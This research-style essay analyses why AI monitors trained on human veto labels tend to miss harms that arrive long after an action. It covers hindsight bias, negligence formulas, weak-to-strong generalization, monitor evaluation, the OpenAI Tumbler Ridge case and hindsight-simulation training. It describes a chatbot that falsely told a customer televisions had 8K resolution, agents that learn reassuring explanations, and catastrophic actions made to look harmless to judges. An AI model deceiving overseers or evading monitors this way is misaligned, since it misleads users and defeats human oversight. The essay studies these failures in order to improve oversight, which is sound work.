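When a court finds that a reasonable person should have foreseen a harm, everyone in the courtroom knows that it happened. If jurors see harms as more foreseeable than people do beforehand, courts probably treat some harms as foreseeable that arise too many steps after the act for an ordinary overseer to foresee. The rulings would then overstate how well human vetoes catch late harms.

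### Why the later judgment may not be the better one

The testimony doesn't show that the committee was wrong, even though the flood happened. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years and had never risen as high as the new bridge. If a flood needs dangerously high water, even a jam in every such year would make the chance of a flood only 5 in 60, or 8.3%, below the 10% threshold. The dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector claimed to remember four or five cases in 40 years, but couldn't recall a specific one when questioned.

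The old records might understate the risk from a new bridge. Still, refusing to pay for an operator was defensible, and one flood doesn't change what the evidence supported at the time.

A flood is still evidence about the risk. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, two of the most popular answers in the experiment. Their overall estimate is 10%. If a flood then comes in the first winter, it was three times as likely under the higher figure, so they should give that figure a weight of three quarters. Their new estimate is 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 5% = 12.5%. The judge's instructions ruled out this reasoning because the city couldn't have known about the flood, but a developer who wants to know how dangerous an action is has no reason to ignore what happened afterwards.

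The experiment can't show how much of the gap came from jurors' estimates of the risk. Among people who made the same choice, committee members and jurors gave similar probabilities. Committee members in favour of the operator put the chance at 15.85% on average, and jurors in favour put it at 17.78%. Some of them may have decided first and then picked a number on the side of 10% that supported their decision. A trial also involves assigning blame, which may be a different task from planning, although Kamin and Rachlinski think hindsight is the better explanation. They also allow that the committee may have been mistaken, because people may underestimate the chance of anything that hasn't happened yet, which they call a "foresight bias".

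There is separate evidence that knowing the outcome distorts judgment. Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, told 169 people about a strawberry farmer whose workers live near a river. She spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens for them. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected storm floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children. People who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely, and that the farmer was more negligent and deserved more blame and punishment.

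This effect is much weaker when the same people see both versions, which suggests that they don't think the outcome should matter so much. Punishment was an exception. About two thirds of the outcome's effect on punishment was not explained by people's judgments of probability or negligence, so they seem to punish partly for the result itself. A monitor trained on labels given in hindsight may therefore learn how bad the result was as well as how risky the action was.

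### The price of a veto

Overseers who foresee less than jurors might still block more actions than jurors would blame, because a veto burdens people much less than a verdict does. The court in the air rifle case made the shopkeeper pay $23,000, while stopping the sale would have lost him only the profit on one air rifle. A court needs a good reason to take money from a particular person, and may worry about fairness or about ruining a railroad. An overseer can stop a command because it looks odd, ask what it is for, and let it through five minutes later.

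If blocking an action has little downside, labellers may do so on a vague suspicion. This is an objection to the argument's second premise, that labellers block an action only when they connect it to a harm.

The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) that shows how little suspicion should be needed. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

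B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury and L is the size of the loss. The 10% threshold in the Duluth experiment comes from this formula, since $100,000 is 10% of $1 million.

Suppose blocking a command would cost a company $1,000 in delayed work, and the command has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss, P × L, is $10,000, ten times the cost of blocking the command, so the overseer should block it. Blocking it would be justified at any probability above one in a million.

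It is hard to know which command carries the risk. Suppose the overseer cannot tell the dangerous command from 999 harmless ones. To the overseer, each of the 1,000 commands then has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing disaster, and P × L falls to $10 per command. Blocking all 1,000 would cost $1 million and avoid an expected loss of only $10,000.

| Decision | B | P | L | P × L | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
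| Winter operator, on the average estimate of committee members against it | $100,000 | 7.03% | $1 million | $70,300 | No |
| Winter operator, on the average estimate of committee members in favour | $100,000 | 15.85% | $1 million | $158,500 | Yes |
| Veto on a command that the overseer can tell is risky | $1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $10,000 | Yes |
| Veto on one of 1,000 commands that look the same | $1,000 | 1 in 100 million | $1 billion | $10 | No |

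A cheap veto can therefore be worthwhile even when harm is unlikely, but not if the overseer can't tell a dangerous command from a harmless one. A cheaper precaution is sometimes worthwhile even then. If copying the logs to another disk before deleting them costs $5, it is worth doing for all 1,000 commands, so nobody has to identify the dangerous one.

The formula also works poorly for outcomes that must never happen. Any finite value of L implies that some chance of the catastrophe is acceptable. If L is infinite, the overseer should block every action that has any chance of leading to the catastrophe, and the agent could do almost nothing.

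People may not block actions on suspicion alone. A veto immediately delays the person waiting for the work, while nobody sees any disaster it prevents. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of the permission requests they see, which suggests they rarely block on a vague suspicion. Software practitioners surveyed about delegating work to agents were warier of some actions, such as deleting files, but that wariness helps only when a dangerous action looks different from a routine one.

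Intentions may matter more for vetoes than for punishment. Kneer and Skoczen describe an influential theory by the psychologist Fiery Cushman that people judge whether an act is permissible mainly by the actor's state of mind, but give much more weight to results when deciding on punishment. A veto is a judgment about what to permit. If people judge AI agents the same way, an overseer will look for signs of a bad purpose and find none when an agent deletes logs to free disk space.

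### Reasons to block that have nothing to do with the late harm

A labeller can also follow a rule. A shop assistant who knew the law against selling air rifles to children could have refused the sale without imagining how anyone might be hurt.

A company's rule against deleting audit logs works the same way, and a monitor can learn from labels given by people who follow that rule, so the second premise is false as worded.

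The study with the balls and paddle suggests that a rule may do more than this. Henne and colleagues gave no reason for their rules, yet people still became more likely to see the forbidden event as the cause of what was coming. An unexplained rule about logs might likewise make a labeller more likely to connect a deletion with later trouble, although nobody in the study had to block anything.

Even a rule written with intruders in mind can be inadequate. If the company requires logs to be kept for 90 days and an intruder goes unnoticed for six months, an agent can obey the rule and still destroy the evidence. The labeller may even feel safer approving the deletion because it complies with a policy.

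People may also block an action that could cause a distant harm because they are worried about a nearer one. A labeller might refuse the Python upgrade, fearing that it will break another project that afternoon. The refusal also prevents the failure at the next restart, which the labeller never considered. Or a labeller might keep the logs because a colleague is using them to find a bug.

This luck lasts only as long as the nearer reason does. Once the colleague has fixed the bug, the agent can propose the same deletion again and the labeller will probably agree, even though the risk from a future break-in has not changed. This safeguard is dependable only if the nearer and distant harms go together in most cases, and in routine maintenance they often won't.

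A narrower version of the premise is still troubling. Labellers are most likely to miss actions that lead to harm later when those actions break no rule they know of, look routine and pose no immediate threat. Some attacks on computer systems depend on people approving such actions, but an agent with no bad purpose can take them too.

### A decision at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced a decision in 2025 involving a rule, a possible distant harm and two responses with very different downsides. Its reviewers were judging a person's conversations rather than an agent's commands, so the case is only loosely comparable to veto data. But it shows how an organisation can make its threshold for acting depend on how distant a harm is.

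O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. In June 2025, an automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers. The company banned the account for breaking its usage policy and considered telling the police, but did not find "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, about a dozen employees discussed contacting the police before management decided against it.

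On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed two family members at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

The company could ban the user for breaking a rule, but it required signs of a credible and imminent threat before referring them to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the same two thresholds. The difference makes some sense under Hand's formula, because a mistaken referral can expose an innocent person's private conversations and send police to their door, while someone banned by mistake loses an account and can appeal.

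Under a test of imminence, delay is a reason not to act, however large the harm. An attack eight months away can fail the test even if a reviewer is fairly sure it will happen. In Hand's formula, delay matters only if it lowers the probability of harm, for instance because a person may change their mind or someone else may step in.

This may not be why OpenAI made no referral. The company's standard required a threat to be both credible and imminent, and its reviewers may have doubted both. Plaintiffs in 30 complaints filed in September, however, allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI disputes this account of how it made the decision.

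The company has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. In December, a federal judge ordered the release of the chat records with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). More of the facts may therefore come out soon.

If the allegation is true, the people who read the conversations foresaw the danger, but their employer did nothing beyond the ban. Whether or not it is true, a record of final decisions would contain the conversations and the label "not referred", so a model trained on it could not learn that the reviewers had disagreed.

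OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. It will now consider a referral even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a means and a time, though the risk must still be imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today under the new criteria. Some of the changes began before the letter, but this judgment about the account came after the attack. By then, like the jurors who knew about the flood, everybody involved knew what had happened.

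Whether the new threshold is better depends partly on how many people write similar things and never hurt anyone, and the letter gives no figure. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) favours more openness from AI companies over more reports to the police. Each additional report affects someone's privacy, and reviewers who think mainly of Tumbler Ridge are likely to overestimate how often such conversations end in violence.

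The ban followed from a broken rule and did not require anyone to predict an attack. It worked in the narrow sense that the user lost the account, but she then opened another one, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

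## What a monitor learns when it imitates human judges

If people tend to miss late harms when they judge actions beforehand, their vetoes will reflect that. The argument's first premise is that a monitor trained on those vetoes will repeat the omission. This is close to a mathematical fact for a simple classifier trained on a great many labels, but it is less certain for a monitor built on a large language model.

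### What training rewards

Saunders and colleagues trained their Blocker with cross-entropy, the standard measure of how wrong a classifier's outputs are. Suppose labellers veto a fraction u of the actions of some kind, and the model gives every action of that kind a score m between 0 and 1. The average cross-entropy, which training tries to reduce, is

−u log m − (1 − u) log(1 − m).

Suppose humans veto a fraction u of one kind of action, and the monitor gives that kind a score of m. The slope of the expected cross-entropy loss with respect to m is −u/m + (1 − u)/(1 − m), which is zero only when m = u. So with enough data, and a model flexible enough to tell the kinds of action apart, the score tends towards the fraction that humans veto.

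This isn't the probability of harm. Let h be the probability that an action of this kind leads to harm, r the fraction of harmful ones that labellers veto, and f the fraction of harmless ones that they veto. Then

u = h × r + (1 − h) × f.

The score is guaranteed to equal h only if labellers veto every harmful action and no harmless one. If actions of some kind always lead to harm and labellers veto 4% of them, the score that minimizes cross-entropy is 0.04. If a model detected the danger and scored these actions at 0.9, its average cross-entropy would be 2.21 instead of 0.17, so further training would push the score down toward 0.04.

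Random mistakes matter much less than systematic ones. If labellers notice every harm but press the wrong button one time in five, they veto 80% of harmful actions and 20% of harmless ones. A monitor that learns these rates and blocks whatever scores above 0.5 will make the right decision every time, although a fifth of its training labels are wrong. More labels make the monitor more reliable by bringing its scores closer to 0.8 and 0.2. But when labellers systematically overlook a kind of harm, more labels only bring its score closer to 0.04.

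An experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of models that learn from weaker models' labels, separates random label errors from errors a model can learn to reproduce. The researchers trained simple classifiers on science questions, using internal features from a model in the GPT-4 family. When they flipped training labels at random, the resulting classifier was much more accurate than its labels. They then trained a classifier on labels from a weaker one that used only some of the same features, which made its mistakes easy to reproduce, and the new classifier did little better than the weaker one. When they added random errors to the weaker classifier's labels, the new classifier learned to ignore the random errors but still reproduced the weaker classifier's own mistakes.

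Two equally accurate labellers can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyses this mathematically and concludes that the best supervisor for a model depends on which errors the model inherits, as well as how many the supervisor makes. An overseer who sometimes misclicks may be a better teacher than a careful one who makes fewer mistakes but never considers intruders.

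### A monitor that agrees with 97% of labels

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 do harm immediately, 100 do harm much later and 9,800 are harmless. Labellers veto 95% of the immediately harmful actions, 4% of those that do harm much later and 3% of the harmless ones. A monitor learns these rates exactly and blocks any action that scores above 0.5.

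| Kind of action | Number | Human vetoes | Monitor's score | Monitor's decision | Labels that match the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate harm | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | Block | 95 |
| Delayed harm | 100 | 4 | 0.04 | Allow | 96 |
| Harmless | 9,800 | 294 | 0.03 | Allow | 9,506 |
| Total | 10,000 | 393 | | | 9,697 |

The monitor agrees with about 97% of the human labels and stops none of the delayed harms.

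This monitor would pass the held-out test that Saunders and colleagues used to decide when the Blocker could replace the human, because the same people supplied the test labels and overlooked the same harms. A monitor that blocked all 200 harmful actions and nothing else would agree with 96.05% of the labels, which is lower than this monitor's score and slightly lower than the 96.07% for a monitor that allowed everything.

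More detailed statistics do little to reveal the harms that the monitor misses. It reproduces only 95 of the 393 human vetoes, which ought to worry a developer, but 294 of the 298 it misses were on harmless actions, so anyone who checks them will mostly find overcautious labellers. The scores are also perfectly calibrated to the labellers' vetoes, since labellers veto exactly 4% of the actions that score 0.04. A random sample of 100 actions marked "allowed" will contain about one that does harm later, and a reviewer will probably allow it again.

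Researchers have found the same problem in less dangerous fields, such as software that detects emotions in text. Tests of this software nearly always use labels from outsiders rather than from the people who felt the emotions. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) points out that if the outsiders make systematic mistakes, the tests can overstate accuracy and hide the bias.

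*MultiSoc-4D* (2026) reports something similar for Bengali social media posts. Language models labelled the posts and overused a default category, which corresponds to "allowed" in veto data. Models of every size, from small classifiers to large language models, scored well on tasks dominated by the default label but failed to generalise to categories that human readers had identified.

### When a lower threshold helps

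Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.035 seems to solve the problem in the invented example, because the monitor would then block everything that scores 0.95 or 0.04 and allow everything that scores 0.03.

But the monitor would have to learn the difference between a veto rate of 4% and one of 3%. With only 100 delayed harms in the data, the standard error of the rate at which judges veto them is about two percentage points, twice the size of the difference. Reducing it to half a point would require about 1,500 delayed harms, and so roughly 150,000 labelled actions. At 0.8 seconds per action, the Pong overseers could have labelled that many in about 33 hours. At five minutes per action, it would take 1.4 years of continuous work.

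Harmless actions also vary in how alarming they look. Suppose a fifth of them look alarming and labellers veto 11% of those but only 1% of the rest, so the average veto rate is still 3%. A threshold of 0.035 now blocks 1,960 harmless actions along with the 100 delayed harms, or about 20 for each delayed harm it stops. If a block costs $1,000 in lost work, the lower threshold is worthwhile when a delayed harm costs more than about $20,000 on average. Disasters cost far more than that, so the lower threshold suits a company guarding against them, provided its staff don't get frustrated and switch the monitor off.

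Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn its task. This works unless the agent needs the alarming-looking actions. In that case, the threshold has to rise above 0.11, which lets the delayed harms through.

No threshold helps if actions that cause delayed harm look safer than ordinary work. Labellers might veto a clearly bounded command, such as one that removes old logs from a single folder, less often than the average harmless action. Any threshold low enough to stop that command would stop nearly everything else too. Lowering the threshold helps only when some labellers were already suspicious of the harmful action.

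Keeping only the majority decision, a common way of cleaning up labels, makes that suspicion harder to find. Suppose three people judge each action independently. For delayed harms, taking the majority lowers the veto rate from 4% to about 0.5%, because anyone who sees the danger is usually outvoted. For harmless actions, the rate falls from 3% to about 0.3%. The cleaned labels have fewer random errors but also contain less of the evidence that a low threshold relies on, so a developer worried about delayed harms would do better to keep every vote.

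### Knowledge that the labellers did not use

The monitor described so far learns only from the labels. A monitor built from a language model also has knowledge from its earlier training, so it may need the labels only to identify the task.

Most veto data would fit at least two rules, "block what leads to harm" and "block what this person would block". In the invented example, the rules disagree almost entirely about delayed harms, which make up 1% of the actions. A developer with 200 labels would have about two examples on which the rules differ, hardly enough to favour either. The model might then learn the first rule because harm is a more familiar concept from its earlier training. With 10,000 labels, 96 delayed harms would be marked "allowed", and the second rule would fit clearly better.

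Models sometimes surpass the weaker teachers whose labels they train on, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. In one experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time, labelled photographs for a stronger model that had learned about images without any labels. The stronger model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. It therefore recovered (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 42%, of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels.

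*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student model that is 60% accurate can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is 70% accurate. It attributes the gain to differences in what the two models have learned, which let the student benefit from the teacher's labels without losing its existing knowledge. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that a student can outperform its teacher this way in a simplified mathematical model. The student learns easy features of the task from its teacher and uses its earlier training for harder features that the teacher can't represent. For a monitor, the easy feature might be that breaking things is bad, and the harder one which services depend on an old version of Python.

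*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that models can be more accurate than their labellers. Its method uses no human labels. It searches for a set of labels that are consistent with each other and that the model can predict well from one another, then trains the model on them. In one test, the model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time, while the model was right about 80% of the time, the same as when it was trained on correct labels.

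When Wen and colleagues instead gave the model examples labelled by people, it did not reach that level. Those labels were right only 53.8% of the time. This result supports the reply, because the model had the ability, and also the first premise, because the human labels failed to bring it out.

Models can also judge intermediate steps without human help. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that scores each step of a solution, trained without labels for the steps or checks on the final answers. It was competitive with models trained on experts' annotations. If something similar worked for an agent's commands, developers would depend much less on what overseers notice. But a mistake in a solution is usually visible in the text, while a late harm often depends on facts about a company that don't appear in the command.

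### When the labels win

The case for expecting a monitor to outperform its human judges weakens as it trains on more of their labels. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a strong model trained directly on unlimited labels from a weaker teacher should end up imitating that teacher perfectly and performing no better. The paper's experiments showed early signs of this. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from mathematical bounds and advises against training for too long. A company that collects more human vetoes to make its monitor safer could therefore remove the knowledge it hoped to use.

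More encouragingly, larger students in the 2023 study copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although the researchers trained all of them on the teacher's labels. The researchers suspect that one model's errors are hard for another to fit.

Human errors may be much easier for language models to imitate, because the models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. To see what would happen if imitation were trivial, the researchers added the teacher's answer to every question, presented as the asker's opinion. With ordinary training, the share of the gap that students recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With a training method that rewards confident answers even when they contradict the labels, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%.

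The data doesn't usually include overseers' decisions in this form. But a rule such as "people allow anything that looks like routine maintenance" is so simple that a model that understands people well will find it quickly. More capable models will probably be better at both foreseeing harm and predicting what a labeller will click. Which ability a monitor relies on may depend on training details that nobody has studied with real vetoes.

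Rare cases create a further problem. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, consider a teacher that learns from data with a small minority group, such as cows photographed in deserts instead of pastures, and then labels new data for a stronger student. With enough labels, the student surpasses its teacher if the minority's share is the same in both datasets, but it may never do so if the shares differ. The student's advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows.

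Late harms could easily be rarer in an overseer's past experience than in a busy agent's work. Liu and colleagues improved their student models by retraining them on the examples the models were most confident about. A monitor's most confident examples, though, might include the routine-looking commands that everybody allows. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes using a model's internal activity to decide which of a weak teacher's labels to trust. A developer could use this method to look for "allowed" labels that the model's internal activity gives some reason to doubt.

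Removing the human labels doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues tested their label-free method on an invented task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than chance. The method can only elicit ideas that are already salient to the model, and this arbitrary preference wasn't one of them. The idea of a dangerous command is presumably salient, but the idea of a routine command that destroys evidence somebody may need months later may not be.

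*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of such methods under harder conditions. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually accurate, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On maths problems, adding a remark that a professor favoured one randomly chosen answer cut most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

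One of their tests is fairly close to a monitor's job. A model had to tell safe sequences of ten computer commands from malicious ones, in which an agent downloaded and ran dummy malware. The researchers measured how often each method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, as they might be in real logs, no method that learned from those sequences scored above 0.75.

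A method that never used them did better. It was trained only on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. So what a large model learns about truth from a trivial task can sometimes transfer to a quite different one, as the reply requires.

These experiments used older Llama models that answered without reasoning first and didn't include ordinary training on human labels, so newer monitors may do considerably better. On the other hand, every malicious sequence contained the harmful final command, while a monitor facing a late harm would have to flag the sequence before anything like that command appeared. Canavan and colleagues also warn that when people can't check the answers, they may not notice that a method has failed until it fails catastrophically.

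### How language models judge causes

When a monitor relies on its own knowledge, much of its understanding of cause and effect comes from human writing. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes people's preference for causes close to the outcome as one of the best-documented findings about causal chains. If language models share this preference, their earlier training may reinforce the labellers' omission instead of correcting it.

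*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people on 144 stories from published experiments. For each story, 25 people said whether a particular person or event had caused the outcome, and the researchers sorted the results into yes, no and ambiguous. GPT-4 did best but matched people on only 43.1% of the stories, whereas guessing would match about a third.

Nie and colleagues also marked each story for factors such as whether the event was abnormal, what kind of norm applied and whether the event came early or late. They measured a factor's influence as the average rate of "yes" answers when it was present minus the rate when its opposite was present. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. Among the models tested, all now very old, abnormality had an even larger effect on one GPT-3.5 model and hardly any on the smallest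 models. In discussing these differences, Nie and colleagues concentrate on norms and say little about time.

A later paper, *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025), used a larger set of 1,093 stories, most of them older ones rewritten by GPT-4o, and annotated the order of events, broken norms and intentions. Models' answers matched people's more often when the models worked through these factors step by step. This could make a monitor worse, because if people overlook a routine deletion when a crime comes after it, a model that judges more like them will overlook it too.

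The largest comparison so far, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), covers 32 models and 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. Some of the questions are based on stories about chains of command. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The platoon leader knows that workers are inside one of them but orders a strike on it anyway. Models rated each person's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high. The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same rating as two psychology experts 58% of the time.

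In that story, the platoon leader makes the kind of free and informed later choice that might displace an earlier act. But the main results combine many sorts of story, so they don't show whether that choice lowered the general's rating. Disagreement between a model and the experts is also hard to interpret, because the model might have assigned the general responsibility for more of what followed, or it might have misinterpreted the story.

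Yu and colleagues also looked for five factors in the internal activity of five smaller models. In the better models, they could detect with nearly 90% accuracy whether a person had acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. Whether the person knew, or should have known, what would happen was harder to detect, especially in the two smallest models. Foreknowledge matters most for late harms, so it would be a bad sign if larger models also represented it weakly.

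Two other studies are less directly relevant. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) compares how four models and 48 people judge the likelihood of events when two causes share one effect, but it doesn't test how they assign responsibility along a chain. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025), models read stories that ended with an event such as a loud noise and included two possible causes. When a story described one of the causes as already completed, models named it less often than people did. Deleting a file is also a completed act, so models might overlook it as a cause even more readily than people do, but explaining a noise in a story is a very different task from overseeing an agent.

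None of this work directly tests whether language models see an earlier act as less of a cause of harm when another person's choice comes later, and nobody seems to have published such a test. It would be easy to run. Researchers could describe the same log deletion to a model with different endings, in which an auditor, a hardware fault or an intruder creates the need for the logs, and ask to what extent the deletion caused the loss. To test the model as a monitor, they would leave out the ending and ask whether to block the deletion.

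## Labels given after the consequences are known

A labeller who fails to foresee a harm can often recognise it once it has happened. The works manager who let the welders restart above floating oil would have decided differently two days later, once he had seen the result. So one remedy for the gaps in veto data is to record the agent's action, find out what followed, and only then ask a labeller whether someone should have blocked the action.

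Labeling actions after their consequences are known works only if it is acceptable to let the harm happen and someone can trace it back to the action that caused it. The first condition is no longer a problem if the harm happens only in a simulation.

### Why immediate feedback can reward false hope

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed a method of this kind for chatbots that give advice. Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which evaluators compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. But the value of advice depends on what happens after someone follows it. An evaluator who judges immediately has to predict that, largely from what the chatbot has just said. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating either by giving better advice or by making people more hopeful about bad advice.

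In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did. An agent that explains its requests to an overseer could also learn to make false claims, because training on approvals rewards any explanation that reassures people.

Let *s* be the true state of the world after the conversation, *z* the customer's state of mind, and U(s, z) the value the customer can expect from whatever they go on to do. The two kinds of feedback then estimate different averages:

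V_foresight = the average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the customer's beliefs, b(s | z)

V_hindsight = the average of U(s, z), with s drawn from a separate model of the world, P(s).

The chatbot can change z, and therefore b, but it can't change P as long as the world model never sees the conversation. In the second formula, the customer's state of mind still determines what they buy, but it no longer affects how good the purchase turns out to be. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model removes the incentive to mislead, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says. A chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the world model consistently overrates.

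### Simulating the purchase

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model acting as the world model then outputs whether the product meets the customer's needs. The evaluator gives feedback after seeing both the conversation and the result. Training is otherwise the same as in RLHF.

An evaluator with partial hindsight learns only about the product the customer chose, while one with oracle hindsight gets full information, including what the other options would have offered.

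A chatbot trained with partial hindsight failed a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and got the racks, so the outcome didn't reveal that they could have saved $180. Similarly, a labeller who sees only what followed an agent's action can't tell whether a different action would have been better.

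Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback improves as the evaluator sees further ahead. Suppose the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, their comparison of two courses of action differs from a complete comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.99 and rewards range from 0 to 1, this limit is about 36 after 100 steps, 0.65 after 500 and 0.004 after 1,000. So if an evaluator tends to choose the better option, and does so more reliably when the gap is larger, their feedback approaches what someone who saw all the consequences would give.

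The error shrinks because the formula gives later harm less weight, so this result is less reassuring about late catastrophes than it seems. At γ = 0.99, a harm 1,000 steps away counts about 1/23,000 as much as the same harm today. Anyone who thinks a disaster next year is as bad as one tomorrow would set γ much closer to 1, and the error would then shrink far more slowly. Even at γ = 0.99, if the worst outcome is a million times as bad, the evaluator has to see about 1,375 more steps to reach the same accuracy.

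### What the chatbot experiments found

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task, the chatbot had access to a table of prices and features that was at least partly hidden from the customer. A larger Llama model served as the customer, evaluator and world model, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The dishwasher customer would score 770/950, or 0.81.

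Two hundred people then shopped with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Each person rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the product. People who had bought nothing received no new information before the second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
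| Simulated customers: satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| Real people: rating before learning the result, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Real people: rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real people: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Real people: regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The real customers liked the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought, so immediate ratings could not have shown which chatbot was better.

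The method didn't need a very good simulator. When the small chatbot's own model replaced the larger one as the world model, true utility with simulated customers fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. In a separate check, the simulated evaluator preferred the same shop as most human participants in all ten scenarios.

### One purchase compared with a break-in

The simulated future in these experiments consists of one purchase decision and the disclosure of its result. Nobody else made a choice in between, and the result depended on a fact already in a table. The median participant finished the whole session in four minutes and 54 seconds.

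The Python upgrade is close to this. A developer could run the upgrade on a copy of the machine, restart it and show the labeller which services failed. The labeller wouldn't have to know that the operating system relied on the old version. Labelling harms like this one after their consequences are known is practical now and would probably fix many mistakes in veto data.

Deleting the audit logs is much harder to judge by simulation. A simulation of the next hour shows only that the disk has more space. A simulation of the next year reveals the harm only if it includes an intruder and an investigator who looks for the missing files. If 2% of simulated years contain a break-in that makes the logs necessary, a developer needs to run 149 one-year simulations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The simulator will never produce an intruder if its builder didn't think of including them.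 Using a language model to generate the simulated events makes the results depend less on what the builder thought of, but the model may mostly generate ordinary years, as people do when they imagine the future.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture the causes at work in long, multi-stage processes, and they propose simulations that adapt to the situation. The labels used to train JANUS, a monitor that forecasts consequences, also come from simulated continuations.

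### A judge who sees the whole transcript

Alignment researchers have also considered training with an "oracle", a judge who reads a whole transcript of what an agent observed and did. The oracle calls a transcript catastrophic if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect it to handle them. Invented transcripts are as useful as real ones, so training can begin before the agent acts in the world. Once the agent is acting, there is no time to consult the oracle.

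If a developer could run the agent in every possible environment, add each catastrophic transcript to its training data with a penalty, and repeat the process, a competent learner would eventually stop causing catastrophes. There are far too many environments to try, so a more practical version trains a second program, the adversary, to play the part of the environment and lead the agent into a catastrophe. The agent starts a real task only after the adversary has failed a fixed number of times in a row.

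This could help with the deleted logs. Rewarding an adversary for catastrophes encourages it to send in an intruder just after the agent has deleted them, so the developer doesn't have to wait for one in 149 random years. But the adversary can use only the moves its simulated world allows.

Another objection, discussed in the proposal itself, is that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge. A human judge is therefore adequate only for weak systems. For stronger ones, the judge should be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system in training and can reliably find out what that system is doing. Judges can also miss harm from agents that aren't especially clever if the transcript ends too soon, since a record ending with "old logs removed, task complete" looks fine to almost anyone.

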